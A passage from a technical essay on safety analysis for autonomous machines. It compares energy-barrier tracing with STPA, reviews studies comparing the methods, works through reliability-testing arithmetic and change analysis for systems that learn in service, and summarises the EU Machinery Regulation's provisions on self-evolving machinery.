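This defence is a little too easy, though, because after any accident an investigator can think of something that would have prevented it and call that a missing barrier. Leveson's own theory is just as flexible, since it attributes accidents to inadequate control, and somebody can always name a control that would have been adequate. An accident that has already happened can't refute either theory, so the fairer test is what each method would lead an analyst to think of beforehand.

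By that test, the objection is partly right. Tracing the reactor's heat leads to the cooling water, but it gives an analyst no reason to read the alarm rule and connect it with a gearbox. At Moerdijk the trace might have gone wrong even earlier. Tests had shown that ethylbenzene didn't react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. An analyst who trusted the old results would have left the reaction off the list of energies. A team using Leveson's method would have had the same false information, but it would probably have listed a runaway reaction as something to prevent, whatever the cause. Leveson analysed Moerdijk after the event, so the case can't show which method would have done better.

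### STPA in four steps

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) sets out four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The team lists the losses that the people with a stake in the system want to avoid, such as a death or a leak of sensitive data. It then lists the hazards. In ETBA a hazard is an energy source that could harm a target, whereas in STPA it is a state of the whole system that could lead to a loss, such as a vehicle being too close to a person.
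2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The team examines each command and describes the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Find the loss scenarios.** The team works out why someone or something might give an unsafe command, and why a safe command might not take effect.

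The handbook's main example is the automatic brake on an airliner. The loss is death or injury, and the hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to something on the ground because it does not slow down enough after landing. The crew arms a brake computer, which commands the wheel brakes. Sensors report wheel speed and whether the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight.

There are four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The last column below applies them to the freight yard.

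| Command to brake | Airliner | Yard tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No braking after landing | No braking for a worker in the lane |
| Given when it is unsafe | Braking during take-off | Hard braking with a badly secured load |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | Braking starts when the worker is already too close |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | Brakes release while a first-aider is kneeling in front |

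Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete". The claim covers the ways a command can go wrong, but the team still has to think of the circumstances that make it wrong, such as the case of the first-aider.

In the first entry for the airliner, the crew has armed the automatic brake, but the computer does not command braking after landing. The computer may have lost power, which is an ordinary failure. It may instead have registered the aircraft as stopped, because the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. Or it may have registered the aircraft as still flying. On a wet runway the tyres can ride on a film of water and turn too slowly to indicate a landing, and a crosswind landing can produce conflicting signals. In these last cases the sensors and the computer may be working as designed.

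The team also has to consider cases where the computer commands braking correctly but the brakes respond too slowly or not at all. Each scenario can lead to a design change, such as a better way to detect touchdown.

The handbook describes a similar real accident, in which a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, stayed closed. The pilots expected them to open as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment.

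STPA would also have led the team developing Uber's test car in Tempe to ask a useful question, which is why the software might not brake for a person crossing its path. One standard answer is that the software has a wrong picture of its surroundings. Checking for this would have led the team to the part of the software that predicted people's movements and discarded the pedestrian's track, though somebody who knew the code would still have had to recognise the problem.

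### Three replies for energy tracing

**STPA needs a list of what can hurt whom.** In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas suggest asking stakeholders what they value and keeping to about seven to ten hazards. They explain how to word hazards and give examples, but no procedure for searching a site for them. They also acknowledge that a control structure usually leaves out purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire might spread. At the freight dock, the diagram would show the dispatch software and the forklift driver but not the 1.2-metre drop between the dock and the ground. An energy trace supplies such physical details. After trying STPA on two industrial robots, Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues published a list of losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (2023). Their list suggests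 that a ready-made starting point is useful.

This reply does not hold when the loss doesn't involve energy, such as a failed mission or a data leak. It is also weaker for obvious hazards, such as "vehicle too close to a person", which any STPA team would list without an energy trace. The trace is more useful for finding less obvious hazards, such as a container that a carrier could push into the next lane.

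**Energy tracing is quick and puts a limit on severity.** The handbook's requirements for the airliner include blanks, such as braking within "TBD seconds" of touchdown, where TBD means "to be determined". The arithmetic of energy and motion can fill them in. Suppose the aircraft touches down at 70 metres per second with 1,500 metres of runway left, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second each second. It needs

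70² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1,225 metres

to stop. That leaves 275 metres, which the aircraft covers in 3.9 seconds if nothing else slows it. If a wet surface reduces the braking to 1.7 metres per second each second, the margin falls to 59 metres, or 0.8 seconds. A computer that takes 10 seconds to register the landing on the dry runway would let the aircraft run off the end at about 41 metres per second, with about a third of its landing energy left.

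The calculation shows how much a delay matters, but not why the computer might be late. Severity is also a poor way to set priorities when nearly every energy on the worksheet is large enough to kill someone, as in the container yard. An energy trace is quick partly because the analyst doesn't investigate the software.

**An analyst can enter an unsafe command as the cause of an unwanted flow.** The worksheet could easily have a column for causes, with an entry such as "dispatch software orders the tractor away while the forklift is inside". But somebody has to think of this first, and a blank column doesn't help with that.

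One solution is to apply STPA's four types of unsafe control action to every command that can release or redirect energy. For the Mars Polar Lander, another of Leveson's examples, an energy trace would list the engines as a barrier against a crash because they slowed the descent. The analyst would then ask what could make the software shut them down too early. Unfolding the landing legs produced false touchdown signals, and the software cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. In Martian gravity, a fall from that height alone produces a speed of about 17 metres per second.

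By this point, though, the analyst has borrowed STPA's central step. The University of York's 2009 method similarly added another technique, HAZOP, to ETBA. Even with such additions, an analyst who follows one energy path at a time may overlook conflicting commands from two controllers.

The two sides are closer than the argument suggests. Leveson wants to extend the older assumptions about accidents rather than discard them. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), published on MIT's STPA website, ranks replacing hazardous materials with harmless ones, Haddon's first strategy, among the most effective measures. On the energy-barrier side, Yang and Haugen (2014) compared the energy-barrier view with six other accounts of major accidents, including Leveson's, in *A Fresh Look at Barriers from Alternative Perspectives on Risk*. They argue that the other accounts can supplement and improve the energy-barrier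 view.

### The criticism from robot safety

In *Teaming with industrial cobots* (2022), Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues make a related criticism of work on collaborative robots. The literature they reviewed concentrated on containing kinetic energy and keeping people apart from machines. They consider this too narrow for robots that share a task with a person, because safety then also depends on how the two coordinate.

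In one of the shared tasks they mention, a person inserts bolts into a plate while a robot tightens them from the other side. The person might notice a crooked bolt and reach back just as the robot begins to tighten it. Limiting the speed of the robot's arm would not protect the person's hand from the turning tool. An energy trace would include the tool and might list "robot waits until the hand is clear" as a barrier. To judge that barrier, the analyst has to know two things that a table of contact limits doesn't include: how the robot can tell that the person has finished, and whether the person knows what the robot will do next.

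Adriaensen and colleagues tried three methods on a real collaborative robot. One was STAMP, the accident model behind STPA. Another, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variations in different tasks can combine to cause trouble. The third, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), maps the links among tasks, people and information. The researchers present all three as additions to the traditional approach. The trial tested whether the methods were feasible for this kind of work, so it doesn't show that they prevent more injuries than contact limits do. The limits are still needed when coordination fails and the arm hits somebody.

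### What the comparisons measured

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. They refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that their handbook gives no direct references for the claim, and the published comparisons are much less decisive.

**Four methods for automated mining.** Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, ran three one-day workshops in 2021 for a study led by the University of Queensland. Each workshop analysed one hypothetical case: self-driving haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting or a remotely operated coal-processing plant. Eight or nine people from industry attended each workshop, together with four researchers, and used four methods:

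- HAZID, a guided discussion of hazards, their causes and their consequences.
- FMECA (failure mode, effects and criticality analysis), which examines how each component could fail and how serious that would be.
- SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience), which considers how people might make decisions, for example by following a procedure, copying a colleague or guessing.
- STPA.

The study compared the participants' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, and not the number of hazards each method found.

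| Method | Overall effectiveness | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.70 | 3.63 |

These differences are too small to show which method is better. The researchers had no surveys from after the haul-truck workshop, so at most 17 people rated the methods after using them. If about two of the 17 had rated STPA one point higher, it would have matched SAfER. Each method also got only 75 minutes, and STPA always came last, when the participants had already analysed the same system three times. Going last could have helped STPA, because the participants knew the system better, or hurt it, because they were tired.

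Hassall and colleagues found that the methods identified similar information and that none was sufficient alone. Participants liked STPA's diagram, although it took some time to draw. The team proposed starting with a diagram of how people and machines interact. The next step would be HAZID for an existing system or a mixture of STPA and FMECA for a new one, followed by a refined version of SAfER.

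For VTT's comparison, three researchers used STPA to analyse an autonomous container system in a container yard, and two others used HAZOP. Only one member of the STPA team had used the method before. Both teams took about the same time. They worked separately but had exchanged some ideas while agreeing on what to analyse, which may have made their results more alike.

Heikkilä and colleagues judged the methods on seven qualities, such as the expertise required, using participants' experiences rather than scenario counts. The two methods produced mostly similar scenarios, including commands that came late or in the wrong order. The main difference was that a HAZOP team looks for deviations from the intended design, and so tends to accept the design itself as safe. With STPA, the team could also consider a system that caused harm while working exactly as its designers intended. STPA was harder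 to learn, though, and produced a lot of text, which sometimes hindered group work. The researchers did not conclude that either method was better overall.

Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, evaluated the four methods for a car's automatic emergency brake. FMEA is FMECA without the rating of how critical each failure is. The evaluation used a theory of why people accept a new technology, which covers factors such as how useful they expect it to be and how much effort it takes. The results therefore bear on whether engineers would adopt a method, but not on how many hazards it would miss. The paper also discusses combining the four methods.

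The strongest evidence for STPA comes from a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues, which Leveson describes as the most scientific comparison with HAZOP. Before a fertiliser plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team analysed its system for removing carbon dioxide and generated 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team had not identified the need to close a particular gas valve when another part of the plant shut down. A separate STPA team, which knew nothing about the fire, then analysed the same system using only information from before the plant opened. With less than half as many people and less than half the time, it anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrective actions.

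That result is impressive, and a real accident is a better test than a survey. But if a plant had an accident after a HAZOP study, the study almost by definition missed something, so STPA could hardly do worse on this test. A fairer trial would also include plants where something went wrong after an STPA analysis. Leveson agrees that there are few scientific comparisons, and notes that many published studies are biased against STPA because they compare expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners.

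### Would finding more hazards settle it?

None of these studies uses a simple count as its main test, which is probably wise. An energy trace might have one row for a tractor hitting a worker. An STPA team might describe six unsafe braking commands and five reasons for each, recording 30 scenarios for the same collision. These could be far more useful to a software engineer, but they are not 30 times as many hazards. A long list may also contain duplicates and trivial entries, which all take time to deal with.

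Counts become more informative when two teams work independently and then compare their lists. Suppose one team finds 40 genuine hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 30 hazards are about half of the total:

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams have found 50 hazards, so about 10 remain. This estimate assumes that one team's chance of finding a hazard doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. In practice both teams are likely to miss the same difficult hazards, so more than 10 probably remain.

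None of the four comparisons tested energy tracing, and neither did two others that included STPA. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared STPA with FMEA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compared STPA with functional hazard analysis and concluded that STPA was the better choice. A result against HAZOP or FMEA can't be assumed to apply to ETBA, which starts from a different question. The lack of a test isn't evidence in ETBA's favour either.

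### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using both methods more clearly than it supports choosing one. No study has tested which should come first, so the order is a matter of judgement. For a machine that moves among people, it makes sense to trace the energies first, because the trace gives the STPA team specific hazards and can show which commands deserve the most attention.

In the container yard, for example, a loaded carrier travelling at 6 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop, so two heading towards each other have to begin reacting when they are at least 30 metres apart. Their safety scanners reach only 4 metres. At full speed, the only barrier that can prevent a head-on collision is therefore the control system's rule that two carriers never have the same stretch of route at the same time. An analyst can tell from the trace that this rule has to work, but not how it might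 go wrong.

An STPA team can continue the analysis from there. The control system might give a stretch to two carriers at once, or release it while the back of the first carrier is still on it. This could happen if a position message arrived late, or if the system recorded where it had sent the carrier instead of where the carrier had gone. The team could then require the system to keep a stretch reserved until a fresh measurement shows that the whole carrier has left. In this yard, STPA should start with the equipment control system, because seven of the twelve worksheet rows depend on it.

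A fenced machine with a few simple commands may not need a full STPA study. For software that only handles data, the team should start with STPA, because there is almost no energy to trace. For systems between these two, the analysts may have to alternate between energy tracing and STPA. For example, if carriers in the yard have to wait for a confirmed position, more of them will stand loaded on the route, and people will be tempted to walk between them. The analysts then need to add a row to the worksheet for a carrier that sets off while somebody is in the gap.

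## Systems that learn or change in service

A worksheet row for a carrier that sets off while somebody is in the gap is accurate only while the carriers and people behave as they did when the analyst wrote it. Tiusanen and colleagues argue that nobody can fully determine an autonomous machine's behaviour in advance, because the machine has to adapt to changing surroundings. *Adaptation in service* is any change in a system's behaviour after the analysis, through online learning, retraining or a software update. People also adapt to the machine, and an unchanged component can become less reliable when its surroundings change.

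These cases affect different columns of the worksheet, though they are easy to confuse. The container yard examples below are invented.

| Case | Column that goes out of date first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A component trained once and then fixed | Barriers | The port issues dark green rain capes, and a detector trained on people in orange jackets starts to miss them |
| A component that engineers retrain and update across the fleet | Barriers, on every carrier at once | A release that recognises damaged containers better is worse at recognising people crouching beside them |
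| A component that learns while operating | Paths | One carrier learns that driving behind the workshop saves 20 seconds, and the route passes a door that isn't on the worksheet |
| People who change their behaviour | Targets | Workers notice that carriers always stop, and begin to cross in front of them instead of using the footpath |

A fixed component is the easiest to test, since its response to a given scene should stay the same. That can lead people at a site to treat the analysis as permanent, although a change in the scene, such as workers wearing rain capes, can make it wrong even if the software hasn't changed.

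Fleet updates keep all six carriers behaving alike, so one set of tests covers them all. However, a bad release is a common cause that weakens the same barrier on every carrier on the same day. Carriers that learn separately avoid this problem, but after a few months they may differ enough that the analyst has to assess each one separately.

The last case does not appear in any software log. If a barrier fails on 1 crossing in 10,000 and workers start crossing three times as often, the site should expect three times as many failures, even though the machine has not changed.

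### What the hardware still limits

The table has no column for energies because the analysis of them usually remains valid after the system learns or changes. A loaded carrier has a mass of 70 tonnes whatever its software has learned, and it can't lift a container higher than its frame allows.

Suppose the carrier's motors can drive it at 8 metres per second, but a software setting limits it to 6. The worksheet lists its energy as 1.26 MJ, but an update that removed the setting would raise this to 2.24 MJ and increase the stopping distance from 15 metres to about 25. The analyst should record the speed the hardware can reach and list the software setting as a barrier.

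Stored energy is a much looser limit. A 300-kilowatt-hour battery holds 1,080 MJ, more than 850 times the carrier's kinetic energy at 6 metres per second. Mass and speed limit the first impact, but the battery is practically inexhaustible for somebody trapped against a wall, as it was for the pedestrian under the Cruise taxi. Only a limit on the motor's force, or on how long it can push, would protect a trapped person.

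A learned controller can also combine energies in ways that nobody analysed, for example by taking a bend at full speed with a container raised. The site therefore needs limits on combinations as well.

Paths, exposure and the reliability of learned barriers have no such limit. Software can send a carrier anywhere it can physically drive, and people can walk wherever nothing stops them.

### Fixed limits outside the learned part

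One response is to put the important limits where the learned component can't alter them. Anderson and Dennis's whisker guard for the robot boat works this way. The container yard could use several such limits, which differ mainly in how much sensing they require.

| Limit | What it has to sense | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete blocks beside the footpath | Nothing | Somebody moves a block to let a van through |
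| Speed governor | Wheel speed | A fitter puts on larger tyres |
| Lower speed limit where people walk | Wheel speed and position | The carrier's position is wrong |
| Separate monitor that stops the carrier | Presence of a person | Fog, or a person below the scanner's beam |

Even the governor depends slightly on sensing. If the new tyres are 5 per cent larger and nobody resets the governor, the carrier goes 5 per cent faster than the governor's reading and has 10 per cent more energy. The error is small, but few sites would think of a tyre change as a change to a safety function.

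A governor set for the scanner makes trips slower. At the scanner's limit of 1.6 metres per second, a 600-metre trip takes 375 seconds. If a retrained camera system really does detect people at 15 metres, the carrier could travel at 4.7 metres per second and finish in 128 seconds. The governor prevents the carrier from using that improvement, and the lost speed grows each time the cameras get better. The yard's owner will sooner or later ask to raise the limit, and whoever agrees is relying on the cameras as a barrier.

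Limits that vary with conditions recover some of the lost time. In assurance templates written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a safety monitor around a learned component, with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, along with recovery actions. They also ask the designer to list *defeaters*, reasons why a claim in the safety argument might not hold. For the yard, the designer might claim that the monitor would have detected the fog. A defeater would be that the monitor views the yard through the same dirty window as the learned component.

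*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for people and robots working together, with a formally verified rule for what the robot may do at each level of risk. When the assessed level is "safe", the robot may continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop. When it is "emergency", the robot may only make an emergency stop. The proof covers the step from the risk level to the permitted action. If a sensor misses somebody and the level is assessed as "safe", the rule still permits the robot to continue, just as a control barrier function stays satisfied when the detector misses a person. The rule also always permits an emergency stop. That is probably sensible for a robot arm, but an unnecessary stop is itself a risk for a carrier with a truck close behind.

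Some newer monitors are themselves learned. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trained a visual detector on recordings of robots succeeding and failing at tasks, then trained a predictor to estimate the risk of a proposed action before the robot takes it. In tests in simulation and on real robots, the warnings balanced accuracy and earliness well. Early warning matters because a monitor that reacts only after a gripper has slipped may be too late. But a monitor like this can't serve as the fixed limit, because its recordings come from particular robots running particular software, and after an update the robot may fail in ways the recordings don't contain. On the worksheet, it is another learned barrier that needs its own evidence.

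### What an update does to the evidence

Suppose a barrier fails on a proportion p of demands, independently each time. The chance that it gets through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.01, a tester needs a run that a barrier with p = 0.01 would survive no more than 5 per cent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

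Showing with 95% confidence that a barrier's probability of failure on demand, p, is no more than 0.01 takes 299 demands without a failure. When p is small, the number of failure-free demands needed is about 3 ÷ p. If the barrier fails once during the run, the test needs 473 demands in total.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free demands needed | Time on a test track, one every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
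| 0.1 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 0.01 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 10 days and nights |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 104 days and nights |

Waiting for real demands can take far longer. In the freight yard, somebody steps into the tractor's path about ten times a year, so 299 demands would take about 30 years.

The 299 successes were recorded on the old version, so strictly the count restarts at zero after an update. A supplier could repeat a 25-hour test for every monthly release, but could not finish a 104-day test before the next release was due.

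Engineers can reasonably argue for keeping old results when most of the software hasn't changed. If an update alters only the colour of a status light, and they can show that the changed code shares nothing with the person detector, they can keep the old results. The argument is harder to make for a retrained model, because training can alter its response to any scene. The argument can also fail for ordinary software, as it did with the Waymo release that made an older rule about priority vehicles dangerous.

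Engineers can preserve some of the evidence by replaying the sensor data from the 299 demands to the new version and checking that it detects the person every time. This is quick and well worth doing. However, if they trained the new version on the same recordings, success on them is weak evidence of how it will perform in new scenes. A recording also can't show what would have happened next if the carrier had braked earlier or taken another path.

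Targeted tests also save time. Suppose an update makes the detector miss every crouching person, and crouching people make up 2 per cent of demands. A hundred randomly chosen demands would fail to reveal the fault 13 per cent of the time, whereas one test with a crouching dummy would reveal it. But the tester has to think of crouching first, and hand-picked tests don't give a failure rate for the real yard.

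Adding up results from successive versions can hide a bad version. Suppose a port runs twelve monthly versions of a barrier and records 25 failure-free demands on each, 300 in all. Eleven of the versions never fail, but one fails on average once in 10 demands. That version has a 7 per cent chance of completing 25 demands without a failure. The average failure rate over the year is 0.0083, which is within the claimed limit of 0.01, but for one month people relied on a barrier whose failure rate was ten times that limit.

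All of this assumes independent demands, and tests of a learned component can easily violate that assumption. Suppose a tester sets up 13 different scenes and runs each 23 times, for a total of 299 runs. If the detector always produces the same output for the same scene, the tester has made only 13 independent observations. Thirteen successes rule out only failure rates above about 0.21.

Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako's remedy is conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor updates a starting belief about the failure rate with the test results, so the answer depends partly on that belief. The conservative version considers every starting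 belief that fits what the assessor is prepared to state and reports the least favourable result (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022).

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies the idea to the chance that software will run without failure. This estimate depends on what the assessor believed before testing. An assessor who begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then sees 299 successes, should put the chance of another 299 at only about 50 per cent. Someone who began with more confidence in the software would give a higher figure from the same tests. Reporting the worst case avoids having to choose between these starting beliefs. The method still requires a model of how failures occur, and an assessor who applies it across an update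 has to justify treating the old and new versions as the same software.

A component that learns continuously may change before any one version has met 299 demands. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, summarise the conclusions of two earlier workshops. Participants held that past behaviour can't predict future behaviour for software and security risks, particularly in systems that keep learning, and they wanted continuous verification for such systems. A record of good performance is still informative about parts that haven't changed, so the claim about prediction is too strong if taken literally, but it fairly describes a detector that adjusts itself every night.

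A site with a detector like that has two practical choices. It can let the detector collect data but keep its behaviour fixed between tested releases, so that fleet updates replace continuous learning. Or it can let the detector keep learning and give it no credit as a barrier.

### Change analysis, and changes nobody notices

MORT has its own procedure for change, called *change analysis*. Knox and Eicher observe that staff, procedures and equipment change constantly in any real operation, and they strongly recommend a detailed change analysis whenever a change is discovered. The analyst compares the new situation with the one analysed before, looking for new hazards and the countermeasures they require, which Knox and Eicher call "counterchanges".

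Suppose the container yard's supplier announces a release that reduces carriers' waiting time by recognising damaged containers and steering round them. A change analysis might look like this.

| Column | What is different | Counterchange |
|---|---|---|
| Energies | Nothing, as long as the governor is separate | Check the governor's setting after installation |
| Paths | Carriers take detours that they used to wait out | Block the detour past the workshop door |
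| Targets | Surveyors inspecting a damaged container now have carriers passing them | Close the lane during inspections |
| Barriers | The person detector uses the same retrained model | Repeat the tests with crouching dummies, and install the release on one carrier first |

Going through the columns takes perhaps an hour and shows that the surveyors are most at risk. The supplier may never have heard of them, and an analyst who accepted the announcement as written would have looked only at containers.

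Bloomfield and colleagues' template for adaptation covers more of the process. It requires an argument that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the arrangements for making changes are adequate. The last point matters for a fleet because a carrier that was switched off on the day of an update may return to work running the old version.

The procedure begins only when somebody detects a change. The supplier knows about fleet updates, even if the port gets only a short announcement. When a carrier learns a new route by itself, possibly nobody knows. People's habits change in full view of their supervisors, but too slowly to notice from one day to the next.

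A site can miss a slow change even while measuring it. At ten encounters an hour, each carrier meets a person about 1,150 times a week, and chance alone moves that count by about 34 in either direction. If encounters grow by 2 per cent a week, each week adds about 23, too few to stand out from the week before, yet after a year encounters have nearly tripled. A supervisor who compared each week's count with the count at the date of the analysis would see an excess of about 120 after five weeks, which chance would seldom produce. Real counts vary more because a ship's arrival brings extra people, so detection would take somewhat longer.

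A similar pattern can occur within a single task. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), the risk in long robotic handling tasks builds up through small deviations and missed preconditions, and seldom comes from one catastrophic event. It is often hard to recognise until the robot has drifted dangerously far from its intended course.

So change analysis can work for changes that nobody noticed at the time, if the site decides in advance what to measure and keeps the original values for comparison. For the yard, useful measures would include encounters per hour, the routes each carrier has driven and the number of times the safety scanner has stopped a carrier. The scanner count is especially helpful because, if the learned cameras begin to miss people, the separate scanner will have to stop carriers more often, and the count will rise before anybody is hurt. A count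 made by the cameras would fall, because it would leave out the people they miss.

Measurements won't reveal every problem. If a detector loses the ability in July to recognize people wearing rain capes, its measured performance won't change until it rains. Knox and Eicher point out that accident rates can look acceptable even when a simple projection of risk would show a high probability of a severe accident. A site should therefore repeat the energy trace at fixed intervals, even if the measurements haven't changed.

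### STPA for systems that adapt

An energy trace can show that a learned route is dangerous, but not why the software might adopt it. In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) extend STPA to find the reasons. They divide a self-adaptive system into a *managed system*, which does the work, and a *managing system*, which changes how the managed system does it. In the yard, these could be a carrier's driving controls and the software that adjusts its speed limit.

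The managing system runs in a loop of monitoring conditions, analysing them, planning a change and executing it. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge. Diemert and Weber note that most earlier methods were built on the assumption that this loop works correctly, and look for faults only in the managed system. Diemert and Weber instead treat the loop as a set of controllers that can each give unsafe commands.

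They sort adaptations into four types by their effect on safety. The third column applies the types to the yard.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't affect a safety function | Changing when the carrier uploads its logs |
| I | Chooses among options shown beforehand to be safe in all conditions | Choosing any speed up to 1.0 m/s |
| II | Chooses among options that are safe only in certain conditions | Choosing 1.6 m/s when the ground is dry |
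| III | Uses options that nobody could show to be safe beforehand | Working out a new route and speed, and checking them at the time |

The failures the analyst has to consider depend on the type. For Type I, the software might choose an option that isn't on the approved list, or the list itself might have become corrupted. For Type II, the software might also have outdated information about the conditions. For Type III, the switch to a safe fallback might happen late or not at all.

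This example shows what can go wrong with Type II. When wet ground halves its braking, a carrier with a 4-metre scanner can stop in time for a person walking towards it only if it is travelling at about 1.0 metre per second or less. If it starts to rain and the store of knowledge still records the ground as dry, the carrier keeps to 1.6 metres per second. It detects the person at 4 metres and is still moving at about 0.9 metres per second when it reaches them, even though the brakes, the scanner and the choice of speed have all worked as designed.

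Diemert and Weber tried the method on three systems.

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Wireless sensor network | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Unmanned underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

Only two of the six hazards directly involve harmful energy: water that gets too hot and an underwater vehicle that comes too close to the terrain. The other four are missing or inaccurate reports and data.

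The trials show that the method can be applied to different kinds of systems. Diemert and Weber say they didn't test whether different analysts would get the same results, or whether the extension finds more than ordinary STPA. They worked from published descriptions, and the water heater was their own toy example. They wrote only one or two scenarios for each unsafe control action, so the counts don't measure thoroughness. The analysis is also done entirely at the design stage.

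The types fit some of the four kinds of change better than others. A carrier that learns its own routes is probably Type III. A detector trained once and then left unchanged has no managing system. Fleet updates could go in the diagram's optional top layer, which is for people or software that influence the managing system. The supplier's engineers would then be controllers who may act on old information. Workers who change their habits appear only as a disturbance from the environment.

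### Hazard analysis while the machine is running

If an analyst can't foresee what a machine will encounter, the machine might do some of the analysis itself. Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2011) argue for this in a two-page conference paper, *Online hazard analysis for autonomous robots*. They say that methods inherited from manufacturing, including hazard analysis at the design stage, aren't appropriate for robots in unstructured surroundings, because these robots have to adapt to a changing environment.

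*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) finds that self-adaptive systems still rarely consider estimated risk when they decide what to do. Traditionally, designers estimate the risk before the system goes into use. The essay calls for systems to weigh risk alongside cost and benefit in every decision at run time.

*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) defines a hazardous state as one from which a loss may follow. After a loss, the states that led to it are added to the set of hazardous states. This lets a robot learn from accidents, but only after one has happened. In an energy trace, by contrast, an analyst can list a raised container on the worksheet before one has fallen.

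*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) comes closest to a conventional hazard analysis. Its system, SafeGate, examines each command before the robot carries it out. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works through a twelve-cell grid of three levels (task, environment and user) by four categories of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential), which the designers adapted from two ISO safety standards. The model records how each hazard could arise and how severe it would be. Commands that pass the checks receive "safety contracts", which the system uses to monitor the robot as it works.

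Given the command "bring the kettle to the table", the model should identify at the task level that hot water scalds. At the environment level it might detect a child on the floor, and at the user level an old man with a tremor. No designer could have written a worksheet for that particular kitchen, so this analysis has an advantage over one done once in an office.

The grid prompts the model to consider physical hazards, but it doesn't divide that broad heading into forms of energy. A designer could add these as further prompts, so that the model has to rule out pressure and gravitational potential energy as well as heat, though this is untested. The analysis would still depend on a learned component, which is the main difficulty. If the robot's camera misses the child, the hazard analysis, the contract and the monitoring will all omit the child. Run-time analysis is best treated as an additional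 learned barrier that operates within limits people have set beforehand.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law is moving in a similar direction with the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes aircraft, ships and most road vehicles, so it would cover machines like the container carriers but not a Waymo taxi.

Manufacturers have to assess the risks of a machine before selling it. Where they intend its behaviour to evolve, the assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable from that evolution. The control system of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" that operates with some autonomy must also meet specific conditions:

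- The machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, to keep it safe.
- The control system must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which the law requires to be kept for one year.

For machinery in general, the regulation forbids both the machine and its operators to change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. A manufacturer whose carrier learns in service would have to show that nothing it can learn is hazardous. This is very hard to show by examining the learning, but much easier if a separate governor and a fixed boundary stay in force regardless of what the carrier learns. The regulation doesn't require this design, but it gives manufacturers a strong reason to choose it.

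Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour are also on a list of products that need special conformity assessment. The list covers products that pose a serious potential risk and have another problem, such as a lack of standards or uncertain methods of risk assessment. The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". A person detector that is trained once and then fixed doesn't evolve after sale in the ordinary sense of the word, so a manufacturer could argue that it belongs on the second list, which includes devices for detecting people and has different procedures.

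Several provisions would help with change analysis. A machine must identify the safety-related software installed on it and collect evidence of any modification to its software. Logs of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years. A port could use this version information to discover an unannounced update.

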